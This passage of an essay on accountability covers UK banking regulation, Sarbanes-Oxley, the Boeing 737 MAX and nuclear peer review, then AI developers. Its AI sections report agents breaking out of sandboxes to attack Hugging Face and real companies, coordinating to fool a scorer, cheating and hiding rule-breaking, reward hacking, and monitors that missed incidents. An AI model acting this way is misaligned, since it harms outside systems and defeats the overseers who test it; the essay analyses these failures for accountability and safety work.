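Simpson and colleagues also note that offenders face a low risk of detection and that fines are often smaller than the harm done. So the studies mostly tested weak penalties and can't show how companies would respond to large ones they expected to pay.

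### The UK's Senior Managers Regime

After the financial crisis of 2007–08, British regulators struggled to punish the people who had run the failed banks, partly because it was unclear who had been responsible for what. Since March 2016, banks have had to settle that in advance. The Senior Managers Regime works like this:

1. The bank assigns each important responsibility, such as its computer systems, to a named senior manager. She has a written statement of what she is responsible for, and a map of the whole bank shows how the statements fit together.
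2. A regulator approves her before she starts. There are two, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA).
3. If the bank breaks a rule in her area, the regulator can investigate her. It has to prove that she failed to take the steps that a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it.
4. If it succeeds, it can fine her, criticise her publicly or ban her from the industry. The bank may not pay the fine for her.

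Banks must certify every year that staff below senior manager level who could do significant harm are fit for their jobs, and basic conduct rules apply to almost everyone.

The third step is close to a negligence rule for managers. The government had planned a much tougher rule that would have presumed a senior manager responsible unless she could show she had acted properly. It dropped this rule before the regime began, as Allen & Overy's *A slow start to enforcement activity under the UK SMCR* explains.

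The case of TSB, a British bank, shows what "reasonable steps" can mean. In April 2018 it moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed and locked many of them out of their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure the bank got enough assurance that its supplier was ready. He had not written the software or run the data centres himself. The PRA used a conduct rule that, like the duty of responsibility, requires reasonable steps. Mondaq's *The King’s Speech* reported in May 2026 that there had still been no case under the duty itself.

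Penalties of any kind have been rare. The regime covered about 48,000 more firms from December 2019, according to the FCA's *FOI0007615 response*. Financial Reporter's *Just one senior manager punished since launch of SMCR* counts 64 FCA investigations, more than half of them still open at the time, and one enforcement action. The one person punished was Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, whom the regulators fined £642,430 in 2018 for his own attempt to identify a whistleblower rather than for a failure to supervise. Mondaq's *Has the FCA made individual responsibility in banking a reality* gives another count, in which 20 of the 24 closed investigations into senior managers ended with no formal action.

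The small number of penalties could mean that managers are all taking reasonable steps, or that regulators can't prove when they aren't. In a PRA survey published in 2020, about 95% of firms said the regime had improved people's behaviour, but they were answering their own regulator. The lawyers writing in Mondaq think the regime has helped to define responsibilities and improve governance but hasn't produced the enforcement its designers wanted. No study has compared similar banks with and without the regime, so its effect on misconduct is unknown.

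The regime also encourages paper compliance, which means producing records that show a duty has been met whether or not the work was any good. A manager who may have to prove that she took reasonable steps has good reason to keep minutes of every meeting. If she asks her staff whether a system is safe and files their answer, she has a useful document, but she has protected customers only if she would have acted on a bad answer.

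Britain is now reducing the paperwork. The Treasury and the regulators consulted on reforms in July 2025, and the first changes took effect on 24 April 2026. Banks now have up to six months to report changes to managers' responsibilities, for example, and more time to apply for approval of a temporary replacement. But some duties became stricter. Mondaq's *Reform Of The SMCR* (2026) notes that a senior manager may now break the conduct rules if she doesn't take reasonable steps to ensure that the firm gives the FCA the information it should.

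On 22 October 2026 the regulators proposed larger changes (National Law Review, *SM&CR Phase 2*, 2026). The proposals would abolish annual certification, and for some senior roles a bank would only have to notify the regulator of an appointment. Chief executives, finance chiefs and chairs would still need approval, and senior managers would still have a duty to take reasonable steps. The PRA expects about 43% fewer applications, according to Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026), and the regulators estimate that firms will save around £2 billion over ten years. They accept that lighter rules may bring some extra risk. They aim to publish final rules by the end of June 2027, and the changes would take effect about six months later if Parliament passes the necessary law.

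### Signing the accounts

American executives have had a similar duty for their companies' accounts since 2002, when Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after huge frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Some executives had claimed that they didn't know what was in their accounts. Now the chief executive and finance chief of every listed company must certify that they have read each quarterly and annual report, that as far as they know it contains no important falsehood, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also take responsibility for the company's internal controls and confirm that they have recently tested them and told the auditors about any serious weakness and any fraud by managers. Anyone who knowingly signs a false certificate under the act's criminal provision faces up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty if they did so wilfully.

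The first chief executive to stand trial under these rules was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its profits by billions of dollars. All five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud. Scrushy said they had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. (He later went to prison for bribery in an unrelated case.) Having certified the accounts, he could not say they were someone else's job, but prosecutors still had to prove he knew they were false. Convictions for false certification have been rare since.

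Executives who certify a whole company's figures often ask the managers below them to certify those for their own divisions. This can reveal problems, because a manager who has to sign may speak up about a figure she doubts. It can also shift blame downward, because the chief executive can point to the managers' signatures and say they misled her.

In a 2008 paper, Cohen, Dey and Lys compared American companies' accounts before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The use of accounting tricks to make profits look better had been growing since 1987 and fell after the act. But managers made more use of other methods, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. These methods are legal and can do more damage to the business. The study had no comparison group, and the act also changed the rules for auditors, so nobody can say how much of the shift was due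 to the requirement that executives certify their companies' accounts. Still, the shift is what one would expect when executives become answerable for one way of reaching a target but remain under the same pressure to reach it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing presented the 737 MAX as an update of a plane that pilots already knew. Its larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. In October 2018 the sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta gave a false reading, and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down until the plane hit the sea. In March 2019 the same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The two crashes killed 346 people.

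Many people blamed the pilots at first. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing pointed out that pilots already had a procedure for switching off the motor that MCAS controlled, and some American politicians said that better-trained crews would have coped. The argument had some merit. The day before the crash, another Lion Air crew had the same fault on the same plane and landed safely, with the help of a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. But two of the three crews known to have faced the fault died, so by the substitution test, the search for responsibility should not stop with the pilots.

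Boeing also had a commercial reason to keep training short. It had promised Southwest Airlines, which initially ordered 150 of the planes, a discount of $1 million on each if pilots needed simulator training. When Lion Air considered simulator training for its pilots in 2017, Boeing staff talked the airline out of it. So a lack of training contributed to the crashes, but the people who decided to limit it were not flying the planes and stood to save money.

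The only employee to go on trial was Mark Forkner, the Boeing pilot who dealt with regulators on training. In 2016 he discovered that engineers had extended MCAS to work at low speeds, and prosecutors accused him of hiding this from the FAA, which then left MCAS out of its training requirements. His lawyers said that he was a scapegoat and that the engineers had not kept him informed. In March 2022 a jury acquitted him in less than two hours. He had not designed the software or chosen to rely on one sensor, so even a conviction would have left those decisions unexamined. No one more senior faced criminal charges. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, lost his job and left with pay and benefits worth about $62 million. He later paid $1 million to settle a regulator's claim that he had misled investors, without admitting that he had done so.

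The case against the company lasted five years. WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) sets out most of the steps:

- In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government, and agreed not to prosecute if it paid a settlement and improved its compliance.
- On 5 January 2024, two days before that agreement was due to expire, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. The department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty.
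- The judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the terms of the plea.
- In May 2025 the department dropped its demand for a guilty plea in exchange for a new deal, arguing that a jury might acquit the company.
- O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025, and an appeals court upheld his decision on 31 March 2026.

The last deal required Boeing to pay a $243.6 million fine, provide $444.5 million for the victims' families and spend $455 million on its own compliance, safety and quality programmes, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). O'Connor wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public", but ruled that he had no power to block it. Boeing's lawyer told the appeals court that more than 60 families supported the deal. Others wanted a trial, including Paul Njoroge, who lost his wife, three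 children and mother-in-law. He said there could be no meaningful accountability without one.

A larger fine might not have changed much. Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months, which cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, about 80 times the fine. The prospect of a loss that large had not made the company careful enough, either because its managers did not see the danger or because those who saw it would not personally bear the loss. Smaller penalties are even easier to treat as a business expense. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, less than half an hour's revenue, for a series of safety violations, some of them connected with the blown-out panel.

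### What would have prevented the crashes

Paul Cassell, the families' lawyer, argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that if Boeing had told the FAA the truth, pilots would have received training that prevented both crashes. That is plausible for Lion Air, whose pilots had never heard of MCAS, but less certain for Ethiopian Airlines. By then Boeing had sent out instructions, and the crew did switch off the motor that MCAS used to push the nose down. The plane was going so fast that they couldn't move the controls by hand, so they switched the motor back on and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Practice in a simulator might have taught them to slow down earlier.

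Redesigning MCAS would have been more reliable. Boeing later changed it so that it compares the two sensors the planes already had, stays off if they disagree, and can't keep overpowering the pilots. Both crashes began with one bad sensor, so these changes would very probably have prevented both, whatever training the crews had.

After the first crash, the FAA could also have grounded the MAX. In December 2018 its own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the planes fly while Boeing worked on the software, and 157 people died in the second crash.

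So accountability could have helped mainly by getting someone to order the redesign. Boeing's engineers had made MCAS much more powerful during development, and not everyone who approved the safety analysis or the training knew. A duty like the British one would have required a named executive to take responsibility for the whole system. An executive who expected to have to show that she had taken reasonable steps would have had a strong reason to ask what happens when the sensor fails. But she might have accepted the answer Boeing's engineers gave at the time, that pilots would recognise the problem and react within seconds. A prosecution years later is even less likely to change such a decision, especially if the defendant is someone like Forkner.

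### Peer review of nuclear plants

American nuclear operators arranged for well-informed outsiders to ask such questions before an accident. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, it sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies. The team spends up to two weeks watching people work, reports to the company's chief executive, and grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. At an annual meeting, chief executives learn how their plants compare with everyone else's.

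INPO can't fine anyone or close a plant. Its influence comes partly from embarrassment, which a chief executive who is in the meeting can't easily pass down to a control room operator. It is also financial, because the industry's insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums, and federal law requires every operator to contribute if an accident at any plant causes damage beyond that plant's own insurance cover. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, because operators believed that one more meltdown could put them all out of business.

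They also know that the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a plant. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, INPO criticised the management for years with little result. In 1987 the commission shut the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a scathing assessment for the board, and the company's top executives soon left. Peer persuasion seems to have needed the backing of a regulator.

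Safety did improve. In 1980 a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the late 1990s it had fewer than one. But the commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and because INPO covered every plant, there is no comparison group. INPO's reviewers, like the commission's inspectors, could miss things. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

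INPO keeps its reports and grades confidential so that staff will speak openly to reviewers from other companies. People who live near a plant therefore can't see its grade and have to trust the chief executives to be hard on one another.

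## What safety research can and cannot fix at AI developers

INPO could press nuclear operators to follow good practice because the industry mostly knew what good practice was. AI developers also face failures that nobody knows how to prevent, which is a reason to put safety research ahead of penalties. Several incidents in 2026 tested how far that reasoning applies.

### How the earlier responses carry over

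Safety research helps an AI developer in roughly the way training helps a nurse, by supplying a missing method. Evaluations then show whether the method works. Accountability affects whether the company uses it when that costs money or delays a product. In the economic model of care, research lowers the chance of harm or makes a precaution cheaper, while accountability raises the developer's share of the loss. System redesign can also help at AI developers. Disconnecting a test computer from the internet protects outsiders in much the same way as storing different strengths of morphine in separate cupboards protects patients.

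The parallel with professionals doesn't hold when the model is what fails, because a lawsuit or a suspension can't deter a model. Many of the recent failures involve agents, which are AI models that can use tools such as a web browser and work through long tasks on their own.

Developers use something like penalties in model training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. But a low score alters the model instead of giving it a reason to take care, so this is closer to redesign than to deterrence. This kind of training also goes wrong easily. If the model cheats and the grader gives it full marks, which researchers call reward hacking, the model will cheat more often. If the developer penalises whatever a monitor catches, the model may learn to evade the monitor. Anthropic's *Improving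 our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a monitor that the company modified because of this risk before using it in model training.

Investigators have one advantage with models because they can restart a model from a chosen point in a task, change what it sees, and count how often it does the same thing again. They can't rerun a nurse's drug error this way, with a different label on the ampoule.

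### The case for research first

Liability can't make a developer use a method that nobody has. A developer that doesn't know how to make a model reliably honest is in the same position as the nurse who had never learned to convert units. In an assessment of its own incidents, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls this work "unsettled science" and says that nobody yet knows how to build tests that show how a model will behave in real use.

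But a developer can also delay a release, keep a model away from the internet, or spend more on research, and a penalty gives it a reason to do so. The argument is a good one for funding research, but it supports relying on research alone only if the developer has to build and release the model on schedule.

### What automated researchers achieved

Research may soon become much cheaper. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could find ways to correct alignment failures in other models, meaning cases where a model doesn't behave as its developer intends. They chose ten failures, including deception, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

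For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a method and used it to train a small AI model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored that model on three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The agents saw the scores but never the questions. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

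(score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A method that raises honest answers from 60% to 80% scores 0.5, because it closes half of the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the benchmark scores by geometric mean, so a method that scored 0.5 on two benchmarks and zero on a third got zero overall. This discouraged agents from pursuing tricks that worked on only one test. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

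For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's behaviour on a benchmark the agents had not seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and to almost all the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Running five agents for that long costs about $130 at the paper's estimate of $4 an hour per agent, plus the cost of training the models, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not help.

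The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could try repeatedly. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflated it. If 150 equally good methods were measured with a typical error of 3 points, the top one would appear about 8 points better than it was.

Monitors also caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, and the researchers excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance, and others hid that they had broken a rule.

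Anthropic lists further limits in its summary of the work. Some failures are too rare or too new for anyone to have built a benchmark for them, and nobody tested whether the improvements last through long training on other tasks. The second limit matters because developers' most capable models go through that kind of training.

Once somebody has defined a failure and built good tests for it, finding a fix may take little time and money. This makes research more attractive, but it also gives developers less excuse for releasing a model with a well-understood fault. Research helps much less with failures that nobody has thought to test for, as two developers discovered in the summer of 2026.

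### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from doing so, to measure their full ability. The models ran as agents in sandboxes, isolated computing environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another.

The agents got out through a software service they all shared, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the shared service as a message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Two of the three investigators work for METR, a non-profit that tests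 AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

Both reports trace much of the behaviour to tasks that the agents could not complete honestly. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI says the agents were looking for the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the solutions better would not stop agents from attacking the scorer.

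The four questions used earlier for the nurse can be put to the people at OpenAI. The investigator starts with what they knew and when:

- On 26 May agents reached the internet without permission. Around that time, an internal team saw this happening and saw agents using a message board.
- On 27 June a security alert led responders to the evaluation, where agents were again using a message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.
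- On 5 July, after the shared service had failed, responders discovered that agents had gained an administrator's control over it. They took it offline and made repairs.
- On 7 July the evaluations resumed. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed these signs and failed to act on them. That judgment is easy to make in hindsight. The staff on call on 27 June were looking at an evaluation that asked agents to hack, so some hacking was to be expected. Other experienced responders might also have let it continue. OpenAI could test this by giving outside engineers the evidence from that day, mixed with alerts that turned out to be harmless, and asking which runs they would have stopped.

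Restarting on 7 July is harder to defend, because OpenAI had found a serious compromise two days earlier. Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI's report says that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not understand its significance.

OpenAI's account gives no sign that anyone knowingly broke a rule. The company is now writing rules about which behaviour staff must report and who can stop an evaluation, which suggests that the old rules were unclear. Punishing the on-call staff would therefore achieve little.

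OpenAI set the conditions its agents worked under. It had connected them to one shared service and let some of them work for far longer than its products allow. It already had a way to monitor models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had used it mainly on agents that write code for its staff, not on research like this. OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because the people who made it already knew what to look for, but even a much later warning would have helped.

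The models also had a fault. OpenAI reviewed earlier model training and found that agents had scored well for getting around restrictions, and did so more often as training went on. Researchers have known about this problem, called reward hacking, for at least a decade, but hundreds of agents cooperating in an attack was new.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and read raw transcripts, so outsiders have checked much of what the agents did. But the scope they agreed with OpenAI excluded the warning signs in May and the company's response to the incident, so the account of management decisions comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The investigators also knew that their report could discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They say this affected some of their judgement calls, though they stand by their conclusions. Hospitals face the same difficulty when they ask staff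 to report errors. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR now wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned changes would remove the cause.

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July it reported that its models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents, and in August it found a fourth. All four happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but somebody had left the connection open by mistake, so the models didn't have to break out of the test environment to get online.

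Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour, because the models had written in their reasoning that the internet they could see was simulated. It later withdrew that explanation after restarting the models at different points and changing the evidence in front of them:

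| Model | What it did in the incident | What happened in the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Carried on despite strong evidence that the systems were real | Clearer evidence made little difference, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised that the company was real but treated it as part of the exercise | It attacked much less often when given clues that nobody had authorised the attack |
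| An internal research model | Stopped once it concluded that the systems were real | It usually carried on with the attack |

The last row illustrates outcome bias. Judged by the outcome, the internal model behaved well, but the reruns suggest Anthropic was lucky. Anthropic now thinks the models tended to explain away inconvenient evidence and pursue their task even when that could cause harm.

The developer's tests before release had not shown how serious the problem was. It has since built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. In the simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. That is a large improvement for a fault of this kind, but still a bad result. The newer models took the harmful action only after correctly describing the setting as simulated, so the 30% rate may not apply to real systems.

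The failures of isolation and monitoring were more ordinary. Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the partner's settings. It generally checked only a sample of evaluation transcripts, and only afterwards. In a letter, the office of US Representative Casar complains that an incident in April went unnoticed for about three months and that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The fourth incident dates from January, so it went unnoticed for even longer.

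| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour that testing had not revealed | Hundreds of agents cooperating to cheat | Models explaining away signs that their targets were real |
| Weak isolation or monitoring | A shared service gave agents a way out, and research runs had too little monitoring | The internet connection was open, and nobody watched most runs as they happened |
| Management choices | Restarting two days after finding a serious compromise, with no clear rule on who could stop a run | Relying on a partner's settings without several independent checks |

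New safety research was necessary only for the top row. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the evaluations had been properly isolated, and staff could have checked the isolation with methods they already had. OpenAI's case is less clear-cut because its agents used software flaws that nobody had known about, but OpenAI could have kept the evaluations switched off after 5 July without new research.

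### Safeguards that developers have but don't use

The simplest objection to relying on research is that a company may not use what its researchers have already developed, and the incidents support it. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company didn't run them on its contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. In model training, too, Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty tasks as false alarms.

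A developer may leave a safeguard off because of its cost. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on this computing, so monitoring costs another $20 million. If the monitoring prevents an average of $50 million of harm a year, it is worth having. But a developer that bears only a tenth of the harm would save $5 million by monitoring, for a net loss of $15 million. Research could change its decision by cutting the cost of monitoring below $5 million, and so could accountability that raised the developer's share of the harm above 40%.

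Forgetfulness and poor organisation probably explain as many of these gaps as cost does. In those cases a developer needs somebody whose job is to check that every safeguard is on, much as hospitals use checklists for surgery.

### Who decides on a release

Researchers can show that a model is unsafe without having the power to block its release. At OpenAI, a group of safety leaders assesses new models and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership decides. A board committee of its parent foundation oversees safety.

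This objection is right about who holds the power, but it doesn't show that executives ignore researchers. OpenAI called off the release of a model in September after the model did badly in safety tests. But research can't settle how bad a result has to be to stop a release. If a model exceeds its authority in one task in 1,000, a researcher can measure that rate and perhaps halve it, but somebody has to decide whether one in 2,000 is low enough.

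A developer can give some of this power to the people closest to the evidence. Under a rule that OpenAI described in August, its monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams if an agent seems to have crossed a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work, whereas on 27 June staff had to find a reason to stop.

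### Whether safety tests measure safety

A developer can also fund safety research that measures the wrong thing. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues combined models' results on ordinary tests of ability into a single score, and found that results on many safety benchmarks rose closely with it. A more capable model would therefore look safer on them even if nobody had worked on its safety. Companies could then present ordinary progress as safety progress, hence the title.

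This was a criticism of particular benchmarks, and some later work avoids the problem. In 2025 Ren and colleagues published MASK, which measures a model's honesty separately from its knowledge. Larger models scored higher on knowledge but not on honesty. Chen and colleagues included MASK among their benchmarks for deception and tested each model before and after half an hour of extra training. General ability could hardly have risen enough in that time to explain the gains.

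A benchmark can measure safety properly and still cover too few situations. Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed real and simulated signs and had no permitted solution. In July OpenAI reported that a model built to work for very long periods had behaved in unwanted ways that the company's usual evaluations had missed. Staff noticed because they had limited the model's use and were watching it. They suspended access, built new evaluations from the behavior they had seen, and restored access once they had improved the model and its safeguards. The research worked well, but it depended on a management decision to limit the model's use at first.

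### Safety in the model and in its surroundings

How safely a model behaves also depends on the software it runs in and the instructions it is given. When OpenAI repeated its evaluation of the same model with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses, the model's tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some early experiments. Someone who studies only the model would miss this effect.

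Developers cannot rely on sandboxes and monitors instead of better models. When OpenAI later set agents to search its training environment for ways out, they found weaknesses in almost every service that gave models limited access to the internet. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from the reasoning that the setting was simulated. A different monitor, which blocks dangerous actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. Because each layer can fail, a developer needs both better models and better sandboxes, but only better models depend heavily on discoveries that nobody has made.

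### Competition and Anthropic's pause pledge

A developer that waits for better safeguards may lose customers to one that doesn't. Suppose a month's delay would save a developer 50 in expected accident costs. It would lose 100 in business if its rival released on time, and 20 if the rival delayed too. If it released while the rival delayed, it would gain 80. Its overall result would be:

| | Rival releases | Rival delays |
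|---|---|---|
| It releases | 0 | 80 |
| It delays | −50 | 30 |

Releasing is better for each developer whatever its rival does. But if both release, both end up with nothing, when they could have had 30 each by delaying. More safety research doesn't change this unless it shortens the delay. Promising to delay doesn't either, since each developer gains by breaking the promise. Outside inspectors could check that both keep it. Liability could also work. If each developer had to bear enough of the harm that delaying saved it 150, delaying would be worth 50 or 130, depending on what its rival did, so it would delay either way.

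Anthropic's best-known commitment ran into this problem. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, the company promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for its models' risks. A new version without that unconditional promise took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if only careful developers stop, less careful ones will set the pace, which could leave the world less safe.

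That may well be true, and it belongs in the lower left-hand corner of the table. But rivals were an obvious risk when Anthropic made the promise in 2023. If a company can rewrite a commitment once it becomes hard to keep, the commitment is weak protection in the cases where it matters most. Anthropic now publishes goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, so outsiders can see whether it is keeping up with its plans, but these goals are voluntary too.

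Anthropic still paused some work after dropping the promise. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month because it was producing them faster than staff could check them, and it found problems in more than 10%. After the July incidents it suspended outside hacking evaluations of unreleased models and paused some of its riskier model training for several weeks. In August it called for a lawful and verifiable system under which all developers would slow down together.

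### The pauses and the shelved release

In August, OpenAI announced that it had also paused part of its model training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the company's first pause in AI development over safety. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, said that companies and countries needed tools for coordinating such pauses.

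The changes did not prevent another escape. In September a research model that was supposed to have no internet access exploited a configuration error and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During its wider review, OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

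On 23 October, OpenAI said it would train its most advanced models without internet access until it had adequate safeguards, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. One reason it gave was the current state of alignment research. This is a sensible way to handle a problem that research hasn't solved, because the company can cut a model's connection without knowing why the model misbehaves. However, the models have to stay disconnected for this to work. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

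OpenAI had meanwhile cancelled a launch. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 29 September that the model had failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty. OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authority or at telling users what it had done. So competitive pressure does not always override safety concerns. But the company was under unusual scrutiny after two escapes, and an earlier version of Astra was already on sale, which made waiting less expensive.

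OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, after a seven-week wait. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) points out that this was days before Anthropic was due to list its shares. OpenAI said the new model was better at professional work and had beaten Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on one benchmark at a fraction of the cost. Customers can judge for themselves whether it makes better spreadsheets, but they can't easily tell whether it stays within its authority more reliably than GPT-6.1 did. For that, they depend on OpenAI's own tests and on any outsiders OpenAI allows to check them.

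## Who can be made to answer inside an AI company

At an AI developer, the staff who know a great deal about a model's faults before its release often lack the authority to hold it back. This makes it hard to say who should answer if the model does harm.

### The problem of many hands

The political scientist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that none of them seems responsible for it. Thompson (1980) rejected the two usual answers, which are to hold either the person at the top or the whole organisation responsible for everything. He preferred to ask whether each official's own acts helped cause the result, and whether she acted knowingly and freely. This makes it possible to check excuses such as "I only gave advice", which is a claim about what caused the decision, and "nobody told me",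 which is a claim about what she knew.

Even more groups work on an AI model than on most software. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, describe how one group defines the task and picks the data, another chooses how to train the model, and others select the best version and monitor it in use. Many products also start from a model that another company built. A bias in the data can grow at each later stage, and the people who find it may never have met the people who picked the data. Cooper and colleagues still think that tracing such harms is a solvable technical problem.

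Sharing a task among many people can also make each of them less careful. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of serious faults when she knows that she alone will answer for a release. Ten reviewers might catch only 10% each if they all assume that somebody else has looked properly. If they miss faults independently, together they will catch about 65%.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were making it easier for people to avoid answering for harm. She described four barriers to accountability, and later worked with Cooper to apply them to AI:

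- Many hands: so many people and companies contribute to a system that nobody can tell whose fault a failure was.
- "Bugs": companies treat software errors as a natural hazard that nobody could have helped.
- The computer as scapegoat: people blame the machine, although it can't bear moral blame any more than a bullet can.
- Ownership without liability: companies claim strong rights over their software, while their terms of service deny responsibility for what it does.

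The second and third excuses are more convincing for AI than for ordinary software, because some errors are unavoidable. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. If it examines 10,000 people, it will misdiagnose 600. Its makers can say they promised that error rate, and they can call anything worse a bug. But somebody decided that 94% was accurate enough to put the system on sale, and that person can be asked to explain the decision.

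Excuses of this kind can become less convincing. According to Cooper and colleagues, many computer scientists regarded machine learning's unfair treatment of some groups as a fault to correct, though they could have dismissed it as unavoidable. It is therefore harder now for a company to blame such treatment on bad luck.

### Blame and the nearest operator

When people look for a human to blame, they often pick the one closest to the accident. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, studied accidents in highly automated systems, including Three Mile Island and the 2009 Air France crash in the Atlantic. She found that blame tended to fall on operators who had only limited control over what the system did. She called such an operator a "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

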